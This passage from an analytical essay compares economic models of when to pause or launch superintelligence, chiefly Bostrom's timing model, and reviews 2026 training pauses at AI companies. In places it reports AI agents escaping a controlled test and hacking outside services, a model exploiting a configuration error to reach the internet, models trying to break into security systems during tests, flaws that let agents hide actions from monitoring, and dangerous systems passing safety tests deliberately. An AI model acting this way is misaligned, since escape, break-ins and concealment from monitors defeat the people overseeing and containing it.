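Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause, and assumes that the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. He originally found that pauses of 5 and 13 years were best in some cases and that no pause was best in many others. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind these results, so neither length is reliable. After correcting the code, he still finds that some pauses are worthwhile.

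All of these planners know the size of the risk, but in reality people disagree about it enormously, and waiting may help them find out. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but might turn out to be harmful, with society learning more about the danger over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster as evidence of safety builds up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly the faster it improves. A more powerful technology brings larger benefits, but it would also do more harm if it went wrong, so it is worth learning more before relying on it.

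In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they do not bear all of the damage it causes. This supports regulation more strongly than a ban. Society in the model can still use the technology in some sectors while learning about its risks, whereas under a ban on superintelligence, researchers would have to learn from weaker systems. The model also concerns misuse in general, and people cannot learn from extinction as they can from harms they survive.

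Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to a different assumption in the models of Jones and others, that a world that stops developing AI is perfectly safe. People already live with nuclear weapons and could engineer dangerous viruses. If the world is already dangerous, technological progress can make it safer by supplying better defenses and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as a society develops, and faster growth would get people through the dangerous period sooner.

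If civilization must spend fifty years at a level of technology that carries a 0.2 percent yearly risk of extinction, the total risk is about 10 percent. Doubling the speed of progress cuts the time to twenty-five years and the risk to about 5 percent. In an early version of this work, Aschenbrenner concluded that even a short period of stagnation could greatly curtail humanity's future.

This argument applies to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, the danger of remaining at a given level of technology, but not in the same way to transition risk, the danger of moving to a new level. In a passage from their paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say that running a dangerous experiment sooner does not change its risk, and that permanent stagnation can avoid the risk altogether. If hurrying makes the experiments more dangerous, faster growth increases transition risk. They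 still find that the safest growth rate is above zero and could be high.

Advocates of a ban mainly fear the transition to superintelligence. A ban would prevent the experiment of building the first one, which could be more dangerous if rushed. It would also stop only one technology while the rest of the economy continued to grow, so it would not cause the general stagnation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about. It would hold back safety only to the extent that superintelligence would have protected people from other dangers.

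Carl Shulman also objected that the early version treats safety policy as a single decision by all of humanity. A commenter quoted his remarks in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the paper. Richer people may want more safety, but rival companies and governments may not provide it. Jones describes the AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to keep racing even if all would be better off slowing down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can reverse their result.

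The other dangers also seem fairly small over a short delay. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates Growiec and Prettner cite, puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at about one in six, with AI accounting for about 10 percentage points. The remaining 7 points come to less than a tenth of a point a year. Even if superintelligence would have ended all of those dangers immediately, a one-year delay would need to lower the risk from superintelligence by only about that much to make up for the extra year of exposure.

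## How long to wait if risk falls with time: Bostrom's model for people now alive

In most of the economists' models, a planner decides whether to use a dangerous AI, or for how long. Bostrom asks when to launch it, given that safety work makes a later launch less dangerous but people die during the wait. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

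Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky heart operation. He rejects some writers' comparison to Russian roulette because a healthy person loses nothing by refusing to play, whereas people who refuse superintelligence will still die. His patient has advanced coronary artery disease and can expect to live for several more months without a bypass operation. The chance of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it rises with time, and the risk accumulates. The operation is much more likely to kill the patient that day, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is, how good life would be afterward, and whether a more skillful surgeon will be available later, which in the model represents progress in safety research.

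The comparison with a heart patient makes a launch look more urgent than it is in the model, because the patient has months to live while the average person in the model has forty years. Someone with forty years left would want much better odds than the patient, or a much larger reward, and Bostrom's case depends on the reward being very large.

### Launch now or never

The first version of the model allows only two choices, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 more years to live on average. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. The figure is slightly too low, because people who have survived to 30 can expect to live past 73.

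If the launch succeeds, people can expect to live another 1,400 years on average, as they would if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties. Bostrom considers this conservative because most deaths at that age have external causes, and superintelligence might also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides.

If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when:

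- (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. At a risk of 90 percent, for example, a launch gives people 140 years on average, three and a half times what they have now. That average combines a 90 percent chance that everyone dies at once with a 10 percent chance that they live for many centuries.

The threshold is far lower if success adds only 20 years, perhaps because superintelligence cures many diseases but does not stop aging. People would have 60 years instead of 40, and launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below one in three. If life after the launch were also twice as good, so that each year counted double, the threshold would be two in three. Bostrom uses these figures to argue that even modest gains can justify a fairly high risk.

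Like Jones's cutoffs, these limits apply only to a choice between now and never.

### Finding the best date

To compare launch dates, Bostrom adds a death rate and a rate of safety progress to the model. Before the launch, each person has a constant yearly chance m₀ of dying, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, to match the 40 remaining years. After a successful launch, the chance falls to m₁, which is 1/1,400. Each year of safety work before the launch reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fraction g. The formulas use a continuous version of this rate, r = −ln(1 − g), so 10 percent progress a year gives an r of about 0.105. The risk is p₀ for a launch today and p₀e^(−rt) for a launch after t years.

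The average number of years that people have left, if the launch comes after t years, is:

- E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

The first term is the life that people get while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow success.

The best date is the one at which a little more waiting neither raises nor lowers E(t). Differentiating E(t), setting the result to zero and canceling common factors gives:

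- (m₀ + r) × p₀e^(−rt) = m₀ − m₁

Since p₀e^(−rt) is the risk at the moment of launch, the rule is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r). Solving for t gives the length of the wait:

- t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If today's risk is already below the threshold, the best wait is zero.

The threshold does not depend on the starting risk. Two people who agree about safety progress but disagree about today's danger would launch at the same level of risk and disagree only about how long it will take to get there. The rule also stays the same as time passes, so if people plan a nine-year wait and then redo the calculation after four years, they will find five years left.

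Suppose the risk is now 50 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. A launch today is worth 700 years on average. Each person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch for every year it is delayed, which loses about 17.5 expected years. The falling risk adds about 74 expected years, and people also live through the year of waiting, so they should wait. As the risk falls, each further year of waiting removes less of it, and people lose more if they die before the launch. At a risk of 18.6 percent, another year of waiting would lose about 28.5 expected years and gain about as many, so people should launch then.

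The table gives the threshold and the best wait for several rates of safety progress.

| Yearly safety progress | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
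| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The 31-year wait comes from the formula. Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years instead, apparently by mistake, since that is the correct wait for a starting risk of 80 percent.

If safety doesn't improve, the threshold is 97 percent, as in the launch-now-or-never version, because a later launch would be no safer than one today. If it improves very slowly, people would die faster than the risk fell. Waiting is worthwhile when progress is very fast, but most of the danger is gone within a year or two, so the best wait is longest at rates in between. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is zero if safety improves by less than about 2.3 percent a year, peaks at 9.6 years for improvement of 7 or 8 percent a year, and is under two years at 90 percent.

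In the model, people launch early both when risk falls quickly and when it falls very slowly, but they accept very different risks. If risk falls by 90 percent a year, they launch within two years, at a risk of about 1 percent. If it falls by 1 percent a year, they launch today and accept a 50 percent chance that everyone dies, because waiting would reduce that chance too little to justify the delay.

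In this model, about 21 percent of people would die of ordinary causes during the 9.4-year wait, which is why it isn't worth waiting longer for the risk to fall to 5 or 10 percent. The 9.4-year wait would still raise a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50 percent to 64 percent, and average remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

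Bostrom then adds three considerations that the basic model leaves out.

People may care less about years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years without a launch are worth about 18. (They would be worth about 23 if everyone lived exactly 40 more years, but in the model some people die soon and others live much longer, and the later years count for little.) A successful launch then makes a person's future less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, and the launch-now-or-never limit falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

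Adding the discount rate ρ to the denominator of the timing formula changes the threshold to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r). With 10 percent safety progress, discounting at 3 percent lowers the threshold from 18.6 percent to 15.1 percent. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the optimal wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

Discounting has a larger effect when safety improves slowly. If risk falls by 1 percent a year from 50 percent, a person who does not discount should launch at once, while one who discounts at 3 percent should wait 29 years. If the risk is now 95 percent, discounting at 3 percent lengthens the wait from 31 years to 93, which is longer than the eighty years that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest might be enough. Nearly everyone now alive would be dead by then, so people who discount this heavily are in effect choosing to live out their lives without superintelligence.

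Life after a successful launch might also be better, with less pain, more money and more free time. Bostrom gives each year before the launch a quality of q₀ and each year after it q₁. Even people who survive the wait then spend each year of delay at the lower quality. With 3 percent discounting, the threshold rises from 15.1 percent to 24.7 percent if life becomes twice as good, and to 32.4 percent if it becomes ten times as good.

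If launching would also make life better, a higher discount rate can shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it. An impatient person cares less about living for centuries, which is a reason to wait, but also dislikes putting off a better life, which is a reason to launch. If life becomes twice as good, the starting risk is 50 percent and safety improves by 10 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 percent to 5 shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. Bostrom attributes the reversal to the difference in quality, but his tables show that the rate of safety progress matters too. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year and the starting risk is 80 percent, the same increase lengthens the wait from 22 years to 31, even though life still becomes twice as good.

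In the launch-now-or-never version, a good enough future justifies any risk short of certain death. When people can wait, even an infinitely good outcome justifies launching immediately only if the risk is no higher than (m₀ + ρ) ÷ (m₀ + ρ + r), or 34.3 percent with 10 percent progress and 3 percent discounting. Someone facing a 50 percent risk should still wait 3.6 years, because a better outcome also makes it more valuable to raise the chance of getting it. At a 50 percent risk, a year of safety work raises the chance of success from 50 percent to 55, a relative gain of a tenth, while death and discounting together reduce the expected value by only about a twentieth.

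Bostrom's third addition is caution about gambling with one's life. The basic model treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. To allow for diminishing marginal utility, Bostrom raises the length of a life to the power of 0.74, which corresponds to a risk-aversion parameter of 0.26. Doubling a lifespan then makes it about 67 percent better, so a person would exchange 40 certain years for a chance of 80 only if that chance were at least 60 percent. The parameter comes from health economists' estimates of how people value length of life. It is far below the 2 or 3 in Jones's cautious cases, but those figures describe how quickly extra consumption loses value.

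The table shows how each addition changes the answer when safety improves by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discounting | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good | 24.7% | none | 6.7 years |
| 3% discounting, life ten times as good | 32.4% | none | 4.1 years |
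| 3% discounting, life twice as good, risk aversion of 0.26 | 17.9% or 20.6% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

With risk aversion, the risk at launch depends on the initial risk. It is 17.9 percent if the initial risk was 20 percent, and 20.6 percent if it was 50 percent. People in the second case accept a higher risk because they have already lived more than eight years while waiting, and they would have had those years even if the launch ended in catastrophe. This makes their plan unstable. If they ran the model again on the planned launch day without counting those years, the best choice would be to wait more than another year.

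The way Bostrom applies risk aversion also exaggerates how much it favors waiting. He first averages over ordinary deaths, then raises the average number of years to the power of 0.74. A death from cancer in the second year of a wait therefore only slightly lowers the average, while a death in a catastrophe counts as a lost gamble. But a cautious person has reason to fear both. In the basic model with a 50 percent starting risk and 10 percent safety progress, Bostrom's method lowers the threshold from 18.6 percent to about 14.6. Applying the same power to each possible lifespan lowers it only to about 18.4, so caution about death is a weak reason to delay when people also die during the wait.

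### Which assumptions drive the answer

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. Changing some of them can lengthen the pause from months to a decade, though others hardly matter.

The figure of 1,400 years has little effect on the threshold. In the basic model with 10 percent safety progress, replacing it with endless life raises the threshold only from 18.6 percent to 19.2 percent, and even a life expectancy of 200 years gives 15.3 percent. This is because, once success would add a century or more of life, people mainly want to live to see it.

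The best wait is longer if success adds only decades of life. With 60 extra years instead of 1,400, the threshold falls to 6.4 percent. A starting risk of 20 percent then calls for a wait of nearly 11 years instead of eight months, and a starting risk of 50 percent calls for about 20 years instead of nine. At 1 percent safety progress, the best wait for a starting risk of 50 percent rises from zero to 74 years. Bostrom's short waits therefore don't apply for someone who expects superintelligence to cure cancer and heart disease but not aging. Better quality of life would shorten the waits somewhat, because people would gain more from each extra year.

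The yearly death rate matters even more, and Bostrom's is too high for short delays. To match an average of 40 remaining years, he gives everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. But only about 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, because most are still young enough to have a low risk of death.

In the undiscounted model, the threshold depends on the share of people dying each year around the time of the launch, whatever people's average remaining life. With a death rate of 0.75 percent, safety progress of 10 percent a year and all else unchanged, the threshold falls from 18.6 percent to 6.0 percent, and the best wait from a 20 percent risk grows from eight months to more than 11 years. The death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, but even at 1 percent a year, the threshold is 8 percent and the wait is nearly nine years. This is also why a simple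 count of deaths puts the break-even risk at about 7 percent for the same rate of safety progress, well below Bostrom's figure.

Using the real death rate makes less difference when life after the launch would be much better, because delay then harms everyone who waits, not only those who die. With 3 percent discounting and life twice as good, it lowers the threshold for waiting from a starting risk of 24.7 percent to 15.5 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best delay is about two and a half years, whereas under Bostrom's figures, launching at once would be best. Medical progress during the wait could lower the death rate and lengthen the best delay further.

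Nobody knows how quickly safety work will reduce the risk, and a wrong guess can do more harm in one direction than the other. Suppose the risk is now 50 percent, and people wait 9.4 years because they expect safety work to cut it by 10 percent a year. If the true rate is only 1 percent, they will have about 612 years left on average, when an immediate launch would have given them 700. If they instead expect 1 percent and launch at once, but the true rate is 10 percent, they will have 700 years when they could have had about 910. In this example, launching too early loses more than twice as many years as waiting too long. People who are waiting can also launch sooner if they see safety work going badly, but they cannot undo a launch. Bostrom's later models let the rate of progress change once the system exists.

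In some cases, the exact length of the wait makes little difference. With Bostrom's death rate and a 20 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is eight months, which gives people on average less than one more year of life, out of about 1,120, than launching today. Waiting two years gives them about 3 fewer years than the best wait, and waiting five gives them about 27 fewer, or 2.4 percent. Waiting five years would lower the risk of extinction from 20 percent to about 12. Someone with even a modest reason for caution that the model leaves out could accept the loss of 27 years.

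The model counts a catastrophe as zero further years of life, so it leaves out futures that people would find worse than death, such as lasting enslavement. If a failed launch could lead to one, the thresholds should be lower. On the other hand, Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone. His thresholds apply to the chance of extinction, so the acceptable chance of building a misaligned system could be higher than the thresholds.

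## When to pause: before the capability exists or just before deployment

The formula for the best launch date assumes that people could launch today and that each year of safety work removes the same fraction of the risk. In the second half of his paper, Bostrom drops both assumptions and divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy (he barely distinguishes AGI from superintelligence). Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and full deployment. A ban lengthens Phase 1, but Bostrom expects a year of delay to improve safety more if it comes early in Phase 2.

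### The expected burst of safety progress

During Phase 1, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they cannot test a system whose design nobody knows yet. Once it exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for the ways it fails, and raise its capabilities slowly. They can also use the system itself to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems. He divides Phase 2 into four sub-phases and gives each a yearly rate of safety progress:

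- 2a: 70 percent a year, for 0.3 years (about 3.6 months)
- 2b: 25 percent a year, for one year
- 2c: 5 or 10 percent a year, for five years
- 2d: 2 percent a year from then on

Phases 2a and 2b together lower a 50 percent risk to about 26 percent in 1.3 years. Progress is slower in Phase 1, so the same reduction would take almost 13 years at 5 percent a year, or about six years at 10 percent.

Bostrom then calculates the best pause, still assuming 3 percent discounting, a life twice as good after success, and mild risk aversion. The table gives his results for 5 percent progress in both Phase 1 and Phase 2c. "Today's risk" is the chance of catastrophe if people could launch now.

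| Time until AGI is possible | Pause if today's risk is 5% | Pause if 20% | Pause if 50% | Pause if 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's model last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Those are the points when a sub-phase ends and progress slows, so the risk no longer falls fast enough to justify waiting. Bostrom chose the lengths of the sub-phases, which partly explains his finding that the best pause lasts months or a few years.

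He gives reasons to expect the burst but no measurements of it, and he uses the same rates for 2a and 2b in all eight scenarios. If AGI is ready now, then with the burst, people facing either a 20 or a 50 percent risk should wait 1.3 years. If safety instead improves by a steady 5 percent a year, with everything else unchanged, people facing a 20 percent risk should launch almost at once, and people facing a 50 percent risk should wait about nine years.

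### Hurrying to the capability

Bostrom also considers what happens if people can shorten Phase 1, the time before AGI exists. Suppose AGI is ten years away, the extinction risk from launching today would be 50 percent, and that risk falls by 5 percent of its level each year until AGI arrives. If nobody changes the pace, the best plan is to launch after 11.3 years, when the risk is about 16 percent. If people could have AGI immediately, they should take it, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 26 percent. They would accept about ten more percentage points of extinction risk to have superintelligence ten years sooner.

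Shortening Phase 1 helps less when the danger is very high. If AGI is five years away and today's risk is 80 percent or more, the best launch date is the same whether or not people can shorten Phase 1. But even with a 99 percent risk today and AGI ten years away, the best total wait is only 10.7 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 32 percent.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, but an online commenter on the paper expected people to quote the slogan in favor of acceleration anyway. The advice to hurry also depends on the doubtful assumption that researchers get the same burst of progress whether they have prepared for ten years or not at all. If they need tools and theories from Phase 1 to learn much from the finished system, hurrying would make the burst smaller.

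The death rate could also change around the time AGI becomes possible. If near-AGI systems doubled it, for example by spreading biological weapons or setting off a war, the best pause would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months, assuming a 20 percent risk and AGI ready now. Bostrom's tables show that if medicine instead cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 years. He thinks a sudden change is more likely to raise the death rate than lower it, because new treatments need trials and then time to spread.

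People could change their plans before treatments for aging arrived. If they became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they could expect a fifty-year wait to carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. If the narrow medical AI that a ban would still permit slowed aging, far fewer people would die waiting for a long ban to end.

### Launching on evidence instead of on a date

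So far, everyone in the model knows how dangerous the system is. In another version, they know only that its risk at the start of Phase 2 is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and they consider all seven equally likely. Safety work lowers the risk through the same four sub-phases. Researchers run a test each time the risk has fallen by a fifth since the last test. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at the time, so a system with a 40 percent risk has a 40 percent chance of failing.

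The average of the seven starting risks is 50 percent, so by the first test, about two months into Phase 2, the average is 40 percent. If the system passes, people should lower their estimate to about 24 percent, because safer systems pass more often. If it fails, they should raise it to about 64 percent. After each result they compare launching with waiting for more safety work and more tests. Bostrom works backward from the last possible date to find the best choice for every date and every state of belief. (Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observed Markov decision process.)

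The result is a policy instead of a launch date. If AGI is ready now and progress in 2c is 5 percent, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that began at 1 percent risk and 8.9 years for one that began at 99 percent. Averaged across all seven possible starting risks, testing lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 percent to 20.6 percent. If progress in 2c is 10 percent, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 percent to 16.9 percent.

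These gains are small because the tests are rare and crude. At 5 percent progress in 2c, researchers run two tests in the first 1.3 years, a third about five months later and a fourth only after six years. One result barely helps distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. Better tests would bring larger gains, provided the people in charge were willing to act on a failed test.

A dangerous system might also pass safety tests on purpose. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. In Bostrom's model, more dangerous systems fail more often. If the most dangerous systems were instead the best at passing, a pass would be weak evidence of safety and could even be a reason for more suspicion.

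### What a ban would give up, and what a late pause needs

A ban stops work before the capability exists, so the extra time comes in Phase 1. At Bostrom's slower rate, a five-year ban would lower the risk by 23 percent of its starting level, less than half the reduction from 1.3 years of study once the system exists. MIRI's ceiling on computation would prevent anyone from having such a system to study. An objector can therefore agree that safety needs more time and still oppose a ban, on the grounds that the extra time would come too early.

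People could pause at both points. Scher and colleagues want their halt to end with a globally monitored project to build superintelligence, and that project could pause again before deployment. In Bostrom's model, ten years of Phase 1 work followed by the burst of safety progress leave a lower risk than the burst alone. He argues against the ban because more people would die during those ten years than the extra safety would save. That argument depends on the death rate, discount rate and size of the burst he assumes.

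A late pause also requires people to keep a dangerous system contained. Bostrom's calculation leaves out any harm a finished system could do before launch. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from a controlled test at OpenAI and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to a research model, far weaker than a superintelligence, that it used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards.

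Suppose an undeployed superintelligence had a 10 percent chance of escaping and killing everyone during a 1.3-year pause. If launching it immediately would give humanity a 50 percent chance of survival, pausing first would still raise that chance to about 67 percent, compared with 74 percent if containment were perfect. The risk of escape is therefore a weak reason to skip the pause once the system exists, but a much better reason not to rush to build it, since researchers could use the extra years to improve containment.

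Competitors may not allow a pause that long. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a four-month lead could get through 2a before a rival caught up, but not 2b. It could get the whole burst only if its rivals stopped too.

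### Three kinds of pause and how they can backfire

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to last too long. If the danger is clear by then, the competitor might agree to stop as well.

A government moratorium could last longer. But if it exempted national security, work might move from civilian laboratories to the military, where there would be less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to outlast its purpose if a popular movement against AI forces it on the government than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. The government could instead allow deployment once a system met safety standards, though officials might struggle to write standards precise enough to apply.

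An international ban with inspections could also cover military projects. Bostrom considers it the most likely of the three to become permanent because it would leave nowhere for development to continue, and he fears that the powers needed to enforce it could lead toward worldwide totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in secret or in the least cooperative states. He sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centers are idle.

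He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits. Some of them would make a later pause harder to get. If governments pause too early, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If campaigners predict disaster and none comes, people may ignore the next warning. Companies might unite against safety researchers, and some campaigners might turn to violence.

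A halt could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt, developers may make a sudden leap when it ends, and society will have had no practice with the systems in between. In the worst case, the halt lasts until people can run superintelligence on home computers, where nobody can control it. An agreement could intensify the rivalry between states, especially if some accused others of cheating. Bostrom also lists recession and empty paperwork as risks.

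Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers are, and preventing one can make another worse. For example, MIRI's agreement would restrict chips and research into better training methods, which should prevent most of the sudden leap but would require more intrusive enforcement. Several of the dangers also apply to the late pause that Bostrom favors. If that pause had to outlast the leader's advantage, governments would need inspectors and an agreement in place beforehand, much as they would for a ban. He grants that a failed campaign could also do some good, such as by bringing more money to safety research.

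### The pauses of 2026

Several AI companies halted training or held back models in 2026. None of them had a superintelligence, so these pauses test only parts of the argument, such as how long a company will stop and what it does with the time.

After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used to run programs in isolated environments during training. The shutdown came on July 20, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, test them with attacks and extend monitoring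 to more of the company's work. The monitoring now adds roughly 20 percent to the computation needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI held back its largest run until August 28.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a large improvement on one test of behavior. The company gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding security systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break in during 56 percent of the tests, and a newer one, Astra, never did. OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behavior, so most of the gain may predate the pause, even though it looks like the rapid gain Bostrom expects. The test also covers only one kind of misbehavior, and nobody can calculate a chance of catastrophe from its results.

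On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after a halt of at most eleven days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the halt, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. In this case, capable systems sped up the work of containing them, as Bostrom predicts. But on October 22, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

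In August, OpenAI had also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections against misuse and unauthorized actions. It had found in evaluations that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. By September 1, the company had judged the new safeguards sufficient for a release. This delay is the closest match to Bostrom's testing policy because it depended partly on tests of an existing model.

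Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, a small example of a leader using its lead to delay a release. Amodei later wrote that this had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blog also reports that Anthropic is keeping some newer models from general release until its tools for detecting misuse improve.

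In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for a slowdown that would provide "an extra year or two". In Bostrom's model, the value of that time depends heavily on when it comes. Two extra years before AGI would lower a 20 percent risk to between 16 and 18 percent, while two years starting on the day AGI was ready would lower it to about 10 percent.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the delay was meant to address safety and security concerns. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*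 (UA.News, 2026). It also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was not good enough by January.

This delay came before the model existed, so it resembles a very short ban more than a late pause. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, six weeks would lower a 20 percent risk only to about 19.8 percent, though moving so many people to safety work could speed up that progress. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about the delay's length. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. However, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

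Amodei's other proposals are closer to a late pause. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to develop more capable ones. He also wants a law that would make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve its successors. Safety work could continue during the wait, which regulators could extend. If the burst of safety progress came as fast as Bostrom assumes, 14 days would lower the risk by about 4.5 percent of its starting level, and 60 to 90 days would lower it by 18 to 26 percent.

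Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. As UA.News describes it, a company would have to prove its safeguards before moving up to the next level of capability. Like Bostrom's testing policy, this makes the length of the wait depend on evidence. But a company that waited alone could lose its lead, and if competitors agreed to slow down together, regulators might treat them as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

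## The long-run future: why counting later generations usually favors waiting

In Bostrom's timing model, launching early is often best mainly because people alive now die during the wait. If later generations count too, the loss from extinction becomes far larger, but the loss from delay grows only slightly, because people born after a late launch could still have good lives. Bostrom made this argument himself more than twenty years before the timing paper.

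### Potential lives lost each second

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom begins with what looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. Stars are burning now whose energy an advanced civilization could use to support happy lives, and until people settle other star systems, that energy goes to waste. He estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own:

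- The supercluster has about 10^13 stars.
- Computers built around one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
- Simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations per second.

Together, the stars could support about 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each lived for a century, a century's delay would lose 10^38 potential lives. Bostrom puts the loss at about 10^29 per second, though the division gives about 3 × 10^28. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, he also gives an estimate for biological humans alone. With ten billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

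Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than about faster technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would lose. By his estimate, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit what it could achieve.

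At that rate, an eighty-year ban would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 1 in 12.5 million. In the count of present deaths, by contrast, each year of delay had to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use that phrase for the value lost if humanity never expands into space, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost by expanding late.

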